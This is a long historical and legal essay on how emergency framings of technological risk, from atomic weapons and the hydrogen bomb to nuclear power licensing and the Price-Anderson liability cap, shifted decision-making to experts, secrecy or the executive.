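# How emergency framings of past technological risks changed who got to decide

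## What an emergency framing is and how it can move a decision

An emergency framing describes a risk as so grave and urgent that the ordinary ways of deciding about it are too slow or too open. Since 1939 scientists, officials and company heads have spoken this way about atomic weapons, nuclear power stations, gene splicing, encryption, terrorism, laboratory work on dangerous germs and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Some of them were right to be alarmed. Whether or not they are justified, such warnings can change who holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to permit, forbid or fund an activity, or to overrule someone who has done so. A question that a town council, a legislature or a single laboratory would normally settle can then pass to a panel of specialists, to officials working from papers the public is not allowed to read, or to a president.

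Lawyers and political theorists have long argued about whether such transfers do any good. Much of the argument is confused from the start because people use "emergency" to mean different things.

### Words, declarations and laws

France went through all of them after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. On 16 November President François Hollande told parliament that "France is at war" with an army of jihadists. E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* uses this speech as its main worked example. Talk of war changes nobody's legal powers, but the state of emergency that Hollande had already announced on the night of the attacks gave the security forces new powers inside France. That was an emergency declaration, a formal legal act that unlocks powers an official does not otherwise have. The state of emergency ended in November 2017. By then parliament had passed an ordinary counter-terrorism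 law that kept milder versions of several emergency powers, and in 2021 it made them permanent.

Each of these ends differently. Alarmed language stops working when people no longer believe it. A declaration expires, or someone revokes it. A law passed in alarm stays in force until a legislature repeals it, unless it has a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date if the legislature doesn't renew it.

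Most of the US president's emergency powers come from statutes and few come directly from the Constitution, according to the Civitas Institute. Congress wrote these statutes in advance for financial panics, epidemics, strikes, energy shortages and much else, and a president can invoke them by declaring an emergency, even without a sudden event. President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in 2019 after Congress had repeatedly refused to pay for a wall there. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2021), an article in a New York University law journal, records politicians of both parties accusing him of inventing a crisis to get around that refusal. Johnson's *Normalizing Emergencies* describes a clearer case from 2025, when the president declared a "national energy emergency" and told agencies to use "all possible authorities" to speed up energy permits, which they would ordinarily handle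 through their existing procedures. In Johnson's view, the label did little except shorten public comment and environmental review.

An emergency framing can move a decision even when no official has declared an emergency, as when researchers stop their own experiments because they fear the consequences.

### How a threat becomes accepted

The standard account of how alarm leads to unusual power comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School. In the 1990s other scholars wanted to widen "security" to include poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen group worried that calling these issues security matters would bring in the state and its methods. Securitization is their name for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

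Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps. An issue starts outside politics altogether, or inside ordinary politics, where people debate it and vote on budgets for it. Then:

1. A speaker with some standing, such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces destruction.
2. The speaker names the threatened object, which must have an accepted claim to survive. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity, an animal species or the planet's climate.
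3. An audience accepts the claim or refuses it. The audience may be the public, or it may be a small circle of political or military leaders. Until it accepts, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and many moves fail.
4. Acceptance makes an exceptional measure legitimate, one that the usual rules would have blocked.

This builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some utterances are acts. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married, not describing a marriage. Buzan and colleagues treat an official's use of the word "security" in the same way. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists three conditions that help the act succeed: the speaker follows the expected script of survival and urgency, the speaker holds a position of authority, and the alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to believe. Wæver's 1995 chapter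 *Securitization and Desecuritization* argues that a state can claim a "special right" by naming a security problem, and that its elites have the last word on what that right includes.

In this theory, a warning goes through the same four steps whether or not the threat is real, so calling something an emergency framing is not an accusation. Wæver would generally prefer to return issues to normal politics, and hopes that analysts can help by asking speakers why they call something a security issue. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at Birmingham, doubts that asking will achieve much. Floyd points out that most speakers raise the alarm because they believe the threat is real, and a theorist who cannot show that they are wrong has little to offer them.

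Two criticisms affect how useful the theory is for the history of technology. Stritzel objects that Buzan and Wæver never settle which audience counts, or how anyone could tell when it has been persuaded. This is a serious gap for decisions about weapons or surveillance, where the only audience may be a president and a few advisers. The second criticism concerns the exceptional measure. Floyd (2016) observes in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* that democracies seldom suspend their rules outright. Instead, they pass new laws, grant new powers, or assign the problem to existing security agencies that had never handled it. Floyd would therefore drop the audience from the definition and count a securitization as successful when someone names a threat, the same person or a subordinate then acts differently, and the speaker justifies the action by pointing to the threat. Historians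 can check those things in documents, which is a large advantage over guessing what an audience believed. The drawback is that quite routine measures will also meet this definition.

The kind of alarm also seems to matter. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) codes 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, separating the language of threat from the language of risk. Threat language points to an imminent harm, usually with an adversary behind it, and supports secrecy and unconstrained action. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports precautions such as safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people trade one good against another. The paper finds both languages in government documents and prefers the language of risk. It studies only what people wrote,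 so it cannot establish who ended up deciding, but it suggests that the two languages push towards different remedies even when the speakers are equally frightened.

### Three ways a decision can move

Suppose a company asks a town's planning board for a permit to make a new industrial gas. Normally, the board's five elected members read a public file, listen to the neighbours and vote, and the losing side can go to court. But this time a chemist warns that one leak could kill thousands.

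The board feels out of its depth and agrees to do whatever a panel of chemists recommends, which moves the decision to experts. The panel works out how likely a leak is, and nobody asks any more whether the town wants the plant at those odds. Next, a ministry moves the decision into secrecy by classifying the panel's leak study, so that by law only people the government has cleared may see it. The ministry has a fair reason, since a saboteur could use the study. But the neighbours and the judge can no longer read the evidence, and neither can a chemist at another university who might have found a mistake in it. Finally, the head of government declares an emergency and settles the permit by order, which moves the decision to the executive. The order might close the site for good or, if the country is short of the gas, open the plant within a week over the panel's objections.

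The town went through all three shifts, but any of them can happen alone. For example, experts can decide in public, and a president can act on published evidence. Emergency power can also be used to advance a technology rather than restrain it. The American energy order of 2025 was an emergency measure to speed up approvals.

### The case for moving it

The most thorough defence of deference to the executive is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. It argues that in an emergency judges should uphold any government action that has a rational basis, which in practice means nearly every action. Posner and Vermeule reason that the executive has better information than a court, can act sooner and can keep a secret, and that the harm may arrive while judges deliberate. They wrote about terrorism, but their reasoning also applies to dangerous technology,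 perhaps with more force. A legislature cannot debate the design of a weapon in open session without making the design public, and few legislators could judge it anyway.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes, then criticises, an account in which the paradigm case for emergency powers is an imminent threat to the state's existence. Ackerman thinks terrorism falls short of that. In his view, major attacks cause short-term panic, and an emergency regime should aim to reassure the public and take effective action for a limited time. Some warnings about new machines and organisms do concern survival, the part of the traditional test that terrorism fails. But the test also requires the threat to be imminent, and far fewer of these warnings include a date. A danger that may be ten years off leaves time for a vote.

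The law professor David Cole gave probably the best answer to Posner and Vermeule in *No Reason to Believe* (2008). He argues that because people rely on the executive to keep them safe, they should doubt that it will give liberty its due weight. Judicial review exists to correct for that neglect. The point holds for any office with a single overriding task, including a scientific one. It does not answer the argument that the executive can act faster than courts, and a defender of deference can fairly ask what a court would have done in the first 48 hours.

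"Emergency Powers for Good", by Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos of Berkeley, proposes a test for courts to decide when emergency power is legitimate even though it changes policy permanently. The test keeps the older requirement of a time limit and adds two more. The measure needs broad agreement across parties and institutions, and it must not burden vulnerable groups disproportionately, even indirectly. The test is stricter than the title suggests, since it rejects two of the three American measures that Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, say they examined in detail. Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student loans fail, and President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes.

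Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, called the consensus requirement "arbitrary and amorphous" and accused Chachko and Linos of trusting in a benevolent dictator. They also objected that fear can produce consensus. Chachko and Linos concede this, but answer that the rule on vulnerable groups guards against frightened majorities and that the time limit stops a frightened agreement from becoming permanent. That answer is reasonable for a bailout, which happens in the open, but it works less well for a classified programme, where the parties that would have to agree may not know there is a decision to make.

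### The case against

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the Harvard literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that leaders use the claim of emergency to persuade citizens to stop deliberating, and that fast action and careful thought are compatible if the thinking comes first. One of Scarry's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A bystander can start chest compressions within seconds because other people worked out the method years before and the bystander practised it. Citizens could likewise settle beforehand who must consent to what. However, one cardiac arrest is much like another, while the first accident with a new technology may resemble nothing anyone has rehearsed. This difference is a strong objection to scripting the response, but a weaker one to settling in advance whose consent a response needs, since people can answer that question before they know what the danger looks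 like.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs traced the growth of American government through two world wars and the Depression. He found that it expanded in each crisis and then shrank only partway. This tendency to keep some of the powers gained in a crisis is called the ratchet effect. Several mechanisms could produce it: new agencies acquire staff and clients who want them to continue, courts set precedents, and people get used to measures that first looked drastic, which then become the starting point in the next crisis.

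Posner and Vermeule reject this, along with the claims that governments act out of panic and that majorities shift the burdens of security onto minorities. They think believers in the ratchet have never explained why a public and a legislature that were able to grant a power should be unable to take it back. A reviewer for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, called their arguments on all of these points cogent but also accused them of some sleight of hand. Vermeule (2008) added that although executives usually gain authority in emergencies, political opponents resist from the beginning and limit how much they gain.

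Some of this dispute is about what counts as evidence. A power that lasts thirty years shows a ratchet only if the danger has passed, since otherwise the power may still be needed. Outsiders can sometimes tell whether the danger has passed, and statistical work on many emergencies helps, but when the evidence about the danger is classified, they have to rely on what the people who hold the power tell them.

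Johnson fears worse harms than slow growth. In Weimar Germany, Hitler used the emergency article of the constitution to help build a dictatorship. Indira Gandhi's government in India jailed opponents under an emergency declared in 1975, though voters removed her from office in 1977. American courts have checked emergency powers only some of the time. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, but in *Korematsu* it upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and Johnson judges that courts have deferred more often than they have resisted. Johnson accepts that emergency measures are not always destructive, but sees danger in blurring the line between crisis action and normal legislation. A separate essay also called *Manufactured Emergencies*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that judges should stop deferring when they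 have reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. If Floyd is right that most people who raise an alarm believe it, this would not address the more common problem of sincere mistakes.

### Judging the results

These arguments are too general to settle any single case. Comparing cases requires putting the same questions to each of them:

- Who held the decision right before the alarm, and who held it afterwards?
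- Who saw the evidence?
- Who could overrule the decision, and did anyone try?
- How did the arrangement end, if it ended?

The second and third best distinguish one shift from another. A panel of scientists whose evidence is public and whose advice a legislature can reject is very different from a panel with neither check, though giving the decision to either counts as moving it to experts.

Whether one decision was better than another depends on five measures. The first is harm averted, meaning deaths, injuries or attacks that would otherwise have happened. The second is errors caught, meaning that somebody noticed a mistaken belief about the danger, in either direction, and the decision changed as a result. The third is the burden of the decision, which includes money, delay and research that nobody did. The fourth is rights, which covers people whom the government watched, detained, silenced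 or shut out of a decision about their own safety. The fifth is reversibility, or how easily a later government or public could undo the choice. A decision can do well on one measure and badly on another, and there is no common unit for comparing a prevented accident with unlawful searches.

People care most about how much harm a decision averted, but this is also the hardest measure to know. Suppose the head of government closes the gas plant and nobody dies. The closure may have saved thousands of lives, or the plant may have been harmless, and the following years would look the same either way. Historians cannot observe the counterfactual, the course events would have taken if someone else had decided. They have partial substitutes. Later experiments may show how dangerous the technology was, another country may have chosen differently, and archives may hold the options that officials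 rejected. But countries differ in many ways at once, and archives on secret programmes open late, with pages missing. Costs and violated rights leave records and people who complain, while a disaster that never happened leaves neither, so a simple tally will tend to undercount the good that emergency measures do. Officials can exploit the same gap by taking credit for every catastrophe that doesn't happen. Historians can check fairly directly in documents whether anyone caught an error and whether anyone could reverse the decision, so a verdict based on those questions deserves more confidence than one based on lives saved.

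## Atomic weapons from 1939: secrecy and presidential control

Physicists were keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, worked out how to release the energy in an atom's nucleus. If a neutron struck a nucleus and knocked out two more neutrons, each could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would keep growing. In *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' letters and telegrams, Weart finds that Szilard was calling in 1935 for something like a conspiracy of scientists, who would share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few trusted countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work and found the idea of secrecy alien.

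In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard took to mean assuming the danger was real. In March, after experiments at Columbia showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the two met with Edward Teller to argue over whether to withhold the results. Fermi disliked the idea, but Szilard and Teller favored it, and Fermi said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority.

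Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit. The journals would delay printing, and the manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, and might have struggled to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken press report had also persuaded his team that the main facts were already public in America. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments about uranium.

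American officials left secrecy to the physicists. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard had already held back a paper on how to build a reactor, and that spring Columbia told Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. Then in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with weapons, published the first step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee of physicists circulated the papers by post and held back the sensitive ones. Within a few weeks, with no official taking part, it controlled what the whole country published on fission. The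 power to decide what to publish had moved from individual authors to a panel of experts, largely with the authors' consent.

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and made secrecy compulsory. Most people on the project knew only what their own job required, and most members of Congress voted money for it without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating war spending, stopped asking about the project at the request of the secretary of war. He got his first full briefing thirteen days after he became president in April 1945. That July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through Army channels, the Army classified it, and Truman apparently never saw it.

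### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, the War Department drafted a bill, sponsored by Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, to keep atomic research under tight government control with a large role for the military. The great majority of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, objected to its weak security, too little military representation, and civilian custody of bombs, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

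The first draft of McMahon's bill favoured openness. But in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in April McMahon's committee added a formal role for the military and what Restricted Data's *liminal 1946* (2013) calls a "draconian secrecy provision". Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of both bombs and reactors. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, but it could build weapons only with the president's express approval, which it had to obtain at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave scientific advice. A Military Liaison Committee could carry complaints through the service secretaries to the president,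 whose decision was final. Congress oversaw the commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

The secrecy provision covered "restricted data", meaning all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This data was secret as soon as somebody thought of it, whereas a document ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Restricted data stayed secret until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Read literally, the provision applied even to a university physicist with no government job who worked out a better way to enrich uranium. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death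 penalty. Congress set no expiry date, although it wrote in the Act's opening that any such law would need revising as people learned more. A new Act in 1954 kept the category.

Civilians held the bombs and elected politicians could question the civilians in charge, so neither generals nor experts had sole control. But voters could see almost none of the evidence. This arrangement faced its first serious test three years later.

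### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Several American scientists wanted to respond by building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a far larger reaction in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Truman had apparently not heard of the idea until early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

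Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In their report, dated 30 October, they gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years if scientists made a concerted effort, and said its power had no upper limit. All eight opposed a crash programme. Six wanted the country to promise unconditionally not to build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to make the same pledge. They argued that the United States could probably detect a rival's test without inspectors and already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

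The commission usually settled questions about new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. This time the consequences seemed too large, so it sent the question to the president in a memorandum of 9 November, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Chairman David Lilienthal and two other commissioners advised against development at that time. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, then go ahead with development if that failed and the military agreed. All five thought that public discussion was necessary and desirable, and that a general debate would give away no secrets because the principles were so well known.

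Truman didn't take that advice. Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the Army's bill in 1945, had mentioned the Super on a New York television programme while complaining about scientists who leaked. When the *Washington Post* noticed, Truman called in McMahon and the attorney general and told them to stop the leaks. Both sides of the debate over the weapon framed it as an emergency, though nobody had declared one. McMahon, who by now chaired the joint committee, had written the president a 5,000-word letter warning that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". On the other side, Fermi and Rabi had called the weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole".

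On 18 November Truman told Lilienthal that he was giving the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Over the next ten weeks, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, the military shared almost none of its thinking about how it would use the bomb, though it had full access to the commission's technical information. Paul Fine, on the commission's staff, calculated that unless the new bombs were very large, they would destroy scarcely more area than fission bombs made with the same materials and plants. He also asked whether there were enough targets for weapons that size. The Defense Department's first draft paper did little more than repeat that the country needed the weapon.

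In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote a critique of the advisory committee's report. Lilienthal asked to show it to Oppenheimer so that the scientists could reply. Truman's staff told Lilienthal that the president considered the critique confidential advice, which excluded the advisers from the debate. On 20 January the joint congressional committee heard the case for the weapon from military witnesses only, then told reporters that it had discussed matters of national defence.

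Johnson, Lilienthal and Acheson met on the morning of 31 January 1950. Johnson had them strike out a clause that would have delayed any decision on production until scientists knew whether the bomb was feasible. Lilienthal objected that nobody had examined the country's growing reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson found little to disagree with but said that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. The three recommended a wider review of strategy but left the commission's chairman off it, partly because the law held the commission accountable by requiring it to keep Congress informed. They then met Truman for seven minutes by Lilienthal's timing, according to an Oxford University Press blog post.

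That afternoon the White House announced that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal held in Truman's papers, the president ordered that no more official information be released without his approval. The advisory committee's members had asked for a public explanation but now had to keep silent, and some considered resigning. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

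The advisers who met in October, the commissioners, the committee of three and the members of the joint committee totalled 33 people. The Joint Chiefs, some staff and a number of weapons scientists also took part. Outsiders had two weeks to respond, from James Reston's front-page story in the *New York Times* on 17 January to the announcement. They didn't know that the president's scientific advisers had proposed a mutual ban, or how many ordinary atomic bombs would have to be given up for a crash programme. Nearly three months of quiet examination had not produced a serious study of what the weapon was for, though Truman told Lilienthal that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not talked.

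Herbert York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers overruled in the closed process had been basically correct, because the United States had a large enough lead in fission bombs to wait and watch. Later in 1950, mathematicians at Los Alamos showed that the design to be tested under Truman's order didn't work, and the bomb became practical only with a new idea in 1951. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, partly because he thought the Soviets would build one anyway, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The Americans tested theirs in 1952 and the Soviets in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness.

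Sakharov's testimony counts heavily against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted. It counts less against the case for waiting, which never depended on Soviet goodwill. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who voted no, had pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

### How one person came to control the launch

No statute says that the president alone may order a nuclear attack. That authority grew out of a series of orders. People often cite the 1946 Act as its source, but the Act deals only with making the weapons and with custody (who physically holds them), according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the historian Alex Wellerstein's website The President and the Bomb.

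The order of 25 July 1945 allowed the air force to drop the first atomic bomb on Japan and others as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman stopped this and required his express authority for any further use. In 1948 he refused to hand the weapons to the military, reportedly saying that he didn't want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. A National Security Council paper that September, NSC-30, reserved the decision to the president. The Atomic Energy Commission kept almost the entire stockpile while Truman was in office. Eisenhower moved most of it to the armed forces and gave some commanders advance permission to use the weapons in extreme circumstances, such as an attack that cut them off from Washington.

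Presidential control began as a restraint on soldiers, which is still a good argument for it. The other main argument is speed, and it became much stronger when both sides built long-range missiles. A missile can cross between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. Requiring a vote might prevent any response at all, and an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to attack. Defenders of sole authority also say that allies rely on an American threat that no committee can block.

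One objection to sole presidential control is that one person can be wrong, unwell or deceived. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape. Officers caught the mistake before it reached the president, but pressure to decide in minutes makes such mistakes more dangerous. Another objection is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons have in practice taken this power from Congress and from citizens.

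The argument from speed applies when missiles are already on their way, but a president considering using nuclear weapons first usually has hours or days, so the argument covers fewer cases than its defenders suggest. For that reason, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed in 2018 that a first strike require the secretary of defense to certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. The president can fire both officials, so this is a modest check, though it would at least force a conversation. Bills in Congress to forbid a first strike without a declaration of war have not passed.

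### What secrecy bought

The strongest example in favor of nuclear secrecy is the carbon measurement that Fermi kept to himself in 1940. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and carbon is cheap and plentiful. German physicists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The Germans could have found the mistake themselves, and they lacked much else that they needed for a bomb. Still, keeping the measurement secret had few drawbacks, and it may have helped to prevent a disaster.

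The wartime project's secrecy worked less well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In 1951 the joint congressional committee estimated that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that without them it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. On these estimates, perfect secrecy about the design would have given the United States a few more years at most, and the actual secrecy gave it less. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar lesson for AI, that even Los Alamos-style security would leave rivals close behind.

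Fuchs had also attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946. By 1950, when Truman's advisers had to keep silent about the idea and American voters could not discuss it, the Soviet government already knew a good deal about it. Secrecy did not keep American officials well informed about the Soviet Union either. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

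Secrecy probably did more to slow countries that had no spies at Los Alamos, but its effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium. The 1946 Act cut off American weapons information even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, and Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952. Between 1964 and 1967, at the request of an American weapons laboratory, three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from published sources. By then, at least, the main obstacle was getting enough plutonium or enriched uranium. This suggests that restricting ownership of those materials did more good than restricting information.

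Civilian custody may also help explain why nobody used an atomic weapon during the Korean War, when some commanders wanted the option. But Truman transferred a few bombs to the Air Force in 1951, and nobody used those either, so his own reluctance may have mattered more than civilian custody of the rest.

### What secrecy hid

Truman conceded in October 1951 that agencies had classified information with "no particular relationship to national security" (Truman Library, 1951). Some of the worst examples of this did not become public for forty years.

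Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and then for the commission injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. They told almost none of the patients what the injections contained. After a New Mexico newspaper identified several of the patients in 1993, President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments and ordered agencies to open their files to it. The committee's final report, in October 1995, reproduced an April 1947 memorandum in which a commission official ordered staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

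The committee found that officials had kept information on human experiments secret because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and damage to their programmes. It also found that researchers who brought surviving patients back for tests in 1973 still did not tell them the real reason. The committee looked only at radiation research on people, so its findings can't show how much other nuclear secrecy had the same motives. But the civilian agency that Congress had created to take atomic energy out of military hands issued the 1947 memorandum less than four months after it opened, and it would soon be judging the safety of nuclear power stations. Congress's joint committee had a legal right to be fully informed throughout, yet it did not expose the injections. A reporter did, followed by an independent review body with access to the files.

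## Nuclear power from 1954: hidden accident studies, public hearings and emergency orders

Until 1954, only the government had owned reactors. That year, a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run them, and Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage this industry and to decide whether its reactors were safe. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the tension between these duties. Extra safety tests could delay the industry that the commission had to create, and some members of Congress were already complaining that the United States was falling behind other countries.

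### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 a group of companies under Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a reactor on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes more fuel than it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The main American experience with fast breeders came from a small experimental reactor in Idaho. Part of its core had melted within about two seconds during a test in November 1955.

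The commission consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts. On 6 June the panel replied that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. Harvey Brooks of Harvard, one of its more optimistic members, thought the one serious argument against a licence was that nobody had built a prototype. Brooks wrote that new technologies always bring surprises, many of which can be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

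The commission did not release the panel's letter. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a hostile House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, demanded the full letter. The commission sent it but asked the Joint Committee to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. Michigan's governor also asked for the letter, and the commission refused.

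Officials had an argument for keeping the letter private, since advisers may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their letters. Harold Price, who ran licensing, also said that he had understood this letter quite differently after talking to the people who wrote it. On 1 August three commissioners voted for a conditional permit and Murray voted against. The company could start building, but it would need a second licence to operate, and by then research was supposed to have answered the safety questions. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but feared that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray asked for the press release to mention that the vote was split, but his colleagues refused.

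Three trade unions forced a public hearing and took the case to court. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the two-step procedure and left the safety questions to the commission. Archibald Cox, the government's chief advocate before the court, wrote that the commission could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted on 5 October 1966, as the safety panel recorded in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). A piece of zirconium, which the builders had added late as a safety measure, had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium. Brooks had warned about this kind of detail. The accident harmed nobody outside the plant, so in this case the commission's staff were not wrong to expect the containment building to protect the public from surprises.

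### The accident study and the liability cap

Anderson got his reforms by attaching them to a bill that the nuclear industry badly wanted. From September 1957 the law required the safety panel to review every application for a power reactor and publish its reports, and the commission to hold a public hearing on each application. The commission disliked these requirements but accepted them to get the rest of the bill. Representative Chet Holifield also wanted an adverse report from the panel to block a licence, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment, so the commission could still ignore the panel's advice.

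The rest of the bill was the Price-Anderson Act, which dealt with who would pay for a disaster. Anderson had asked how bad a disaster could be, and in March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the commission an answer in a study known by its document number, WASH-740. The study considered a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts, small by later standards, about thirty miles from a large city. It assumed the reactor had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive material. In the worst case, half of that material escaped into the air. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, the accident would have killed between zero and 3,400 people, injured up to 43,000 and caused between $500,000 and $7 billion of damage.

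The study said much less about how likely such an accident was. Many of the experts consulted refused to estimate the odds. Those who did put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, figures that the study described as having "no demonstrable basis in fact". Using the most pessimistic estimate and assuming a hundred reactors, the study calculated that a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in fifty million, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident.

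The commission published the study, and *Time* magazine later judged that the study's example had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power than any other argument. This is the best evidence that the officials who feared openness had reason to. Newspapers could print 3,400 deaths in a headline, but nobody could give readers a trustworthy estimate of how likely such an accident was.

Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. Under Price-Anderson the government added up to $500 million, and the company owed victims nothing beyond that total, which was 8 per cent of the worst-case damage in WASH-740. General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a reactor in Illinois without such a law, while Holifield called it a subsidy. More recently, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends the arrangement and wants a similar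 one for AI developers. Trout argues that a bankrupt company cannot pay large damages anyway, and that a cap makes the risk insurable, which brings in insurers who inspect the plants. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, reply in effect that capping the payment does not limit the harm. Both arguments are sound, but neither addresses whether people living near the plants consented to the risk. They took on the uninsured part through a bill that the House debated for two hours while struggling to keep a quorum. Congress at first limited the scheme to ten years but has extended it every time since, most recently in 2024 for another forty, though the money available has grown to more than $16 billion.

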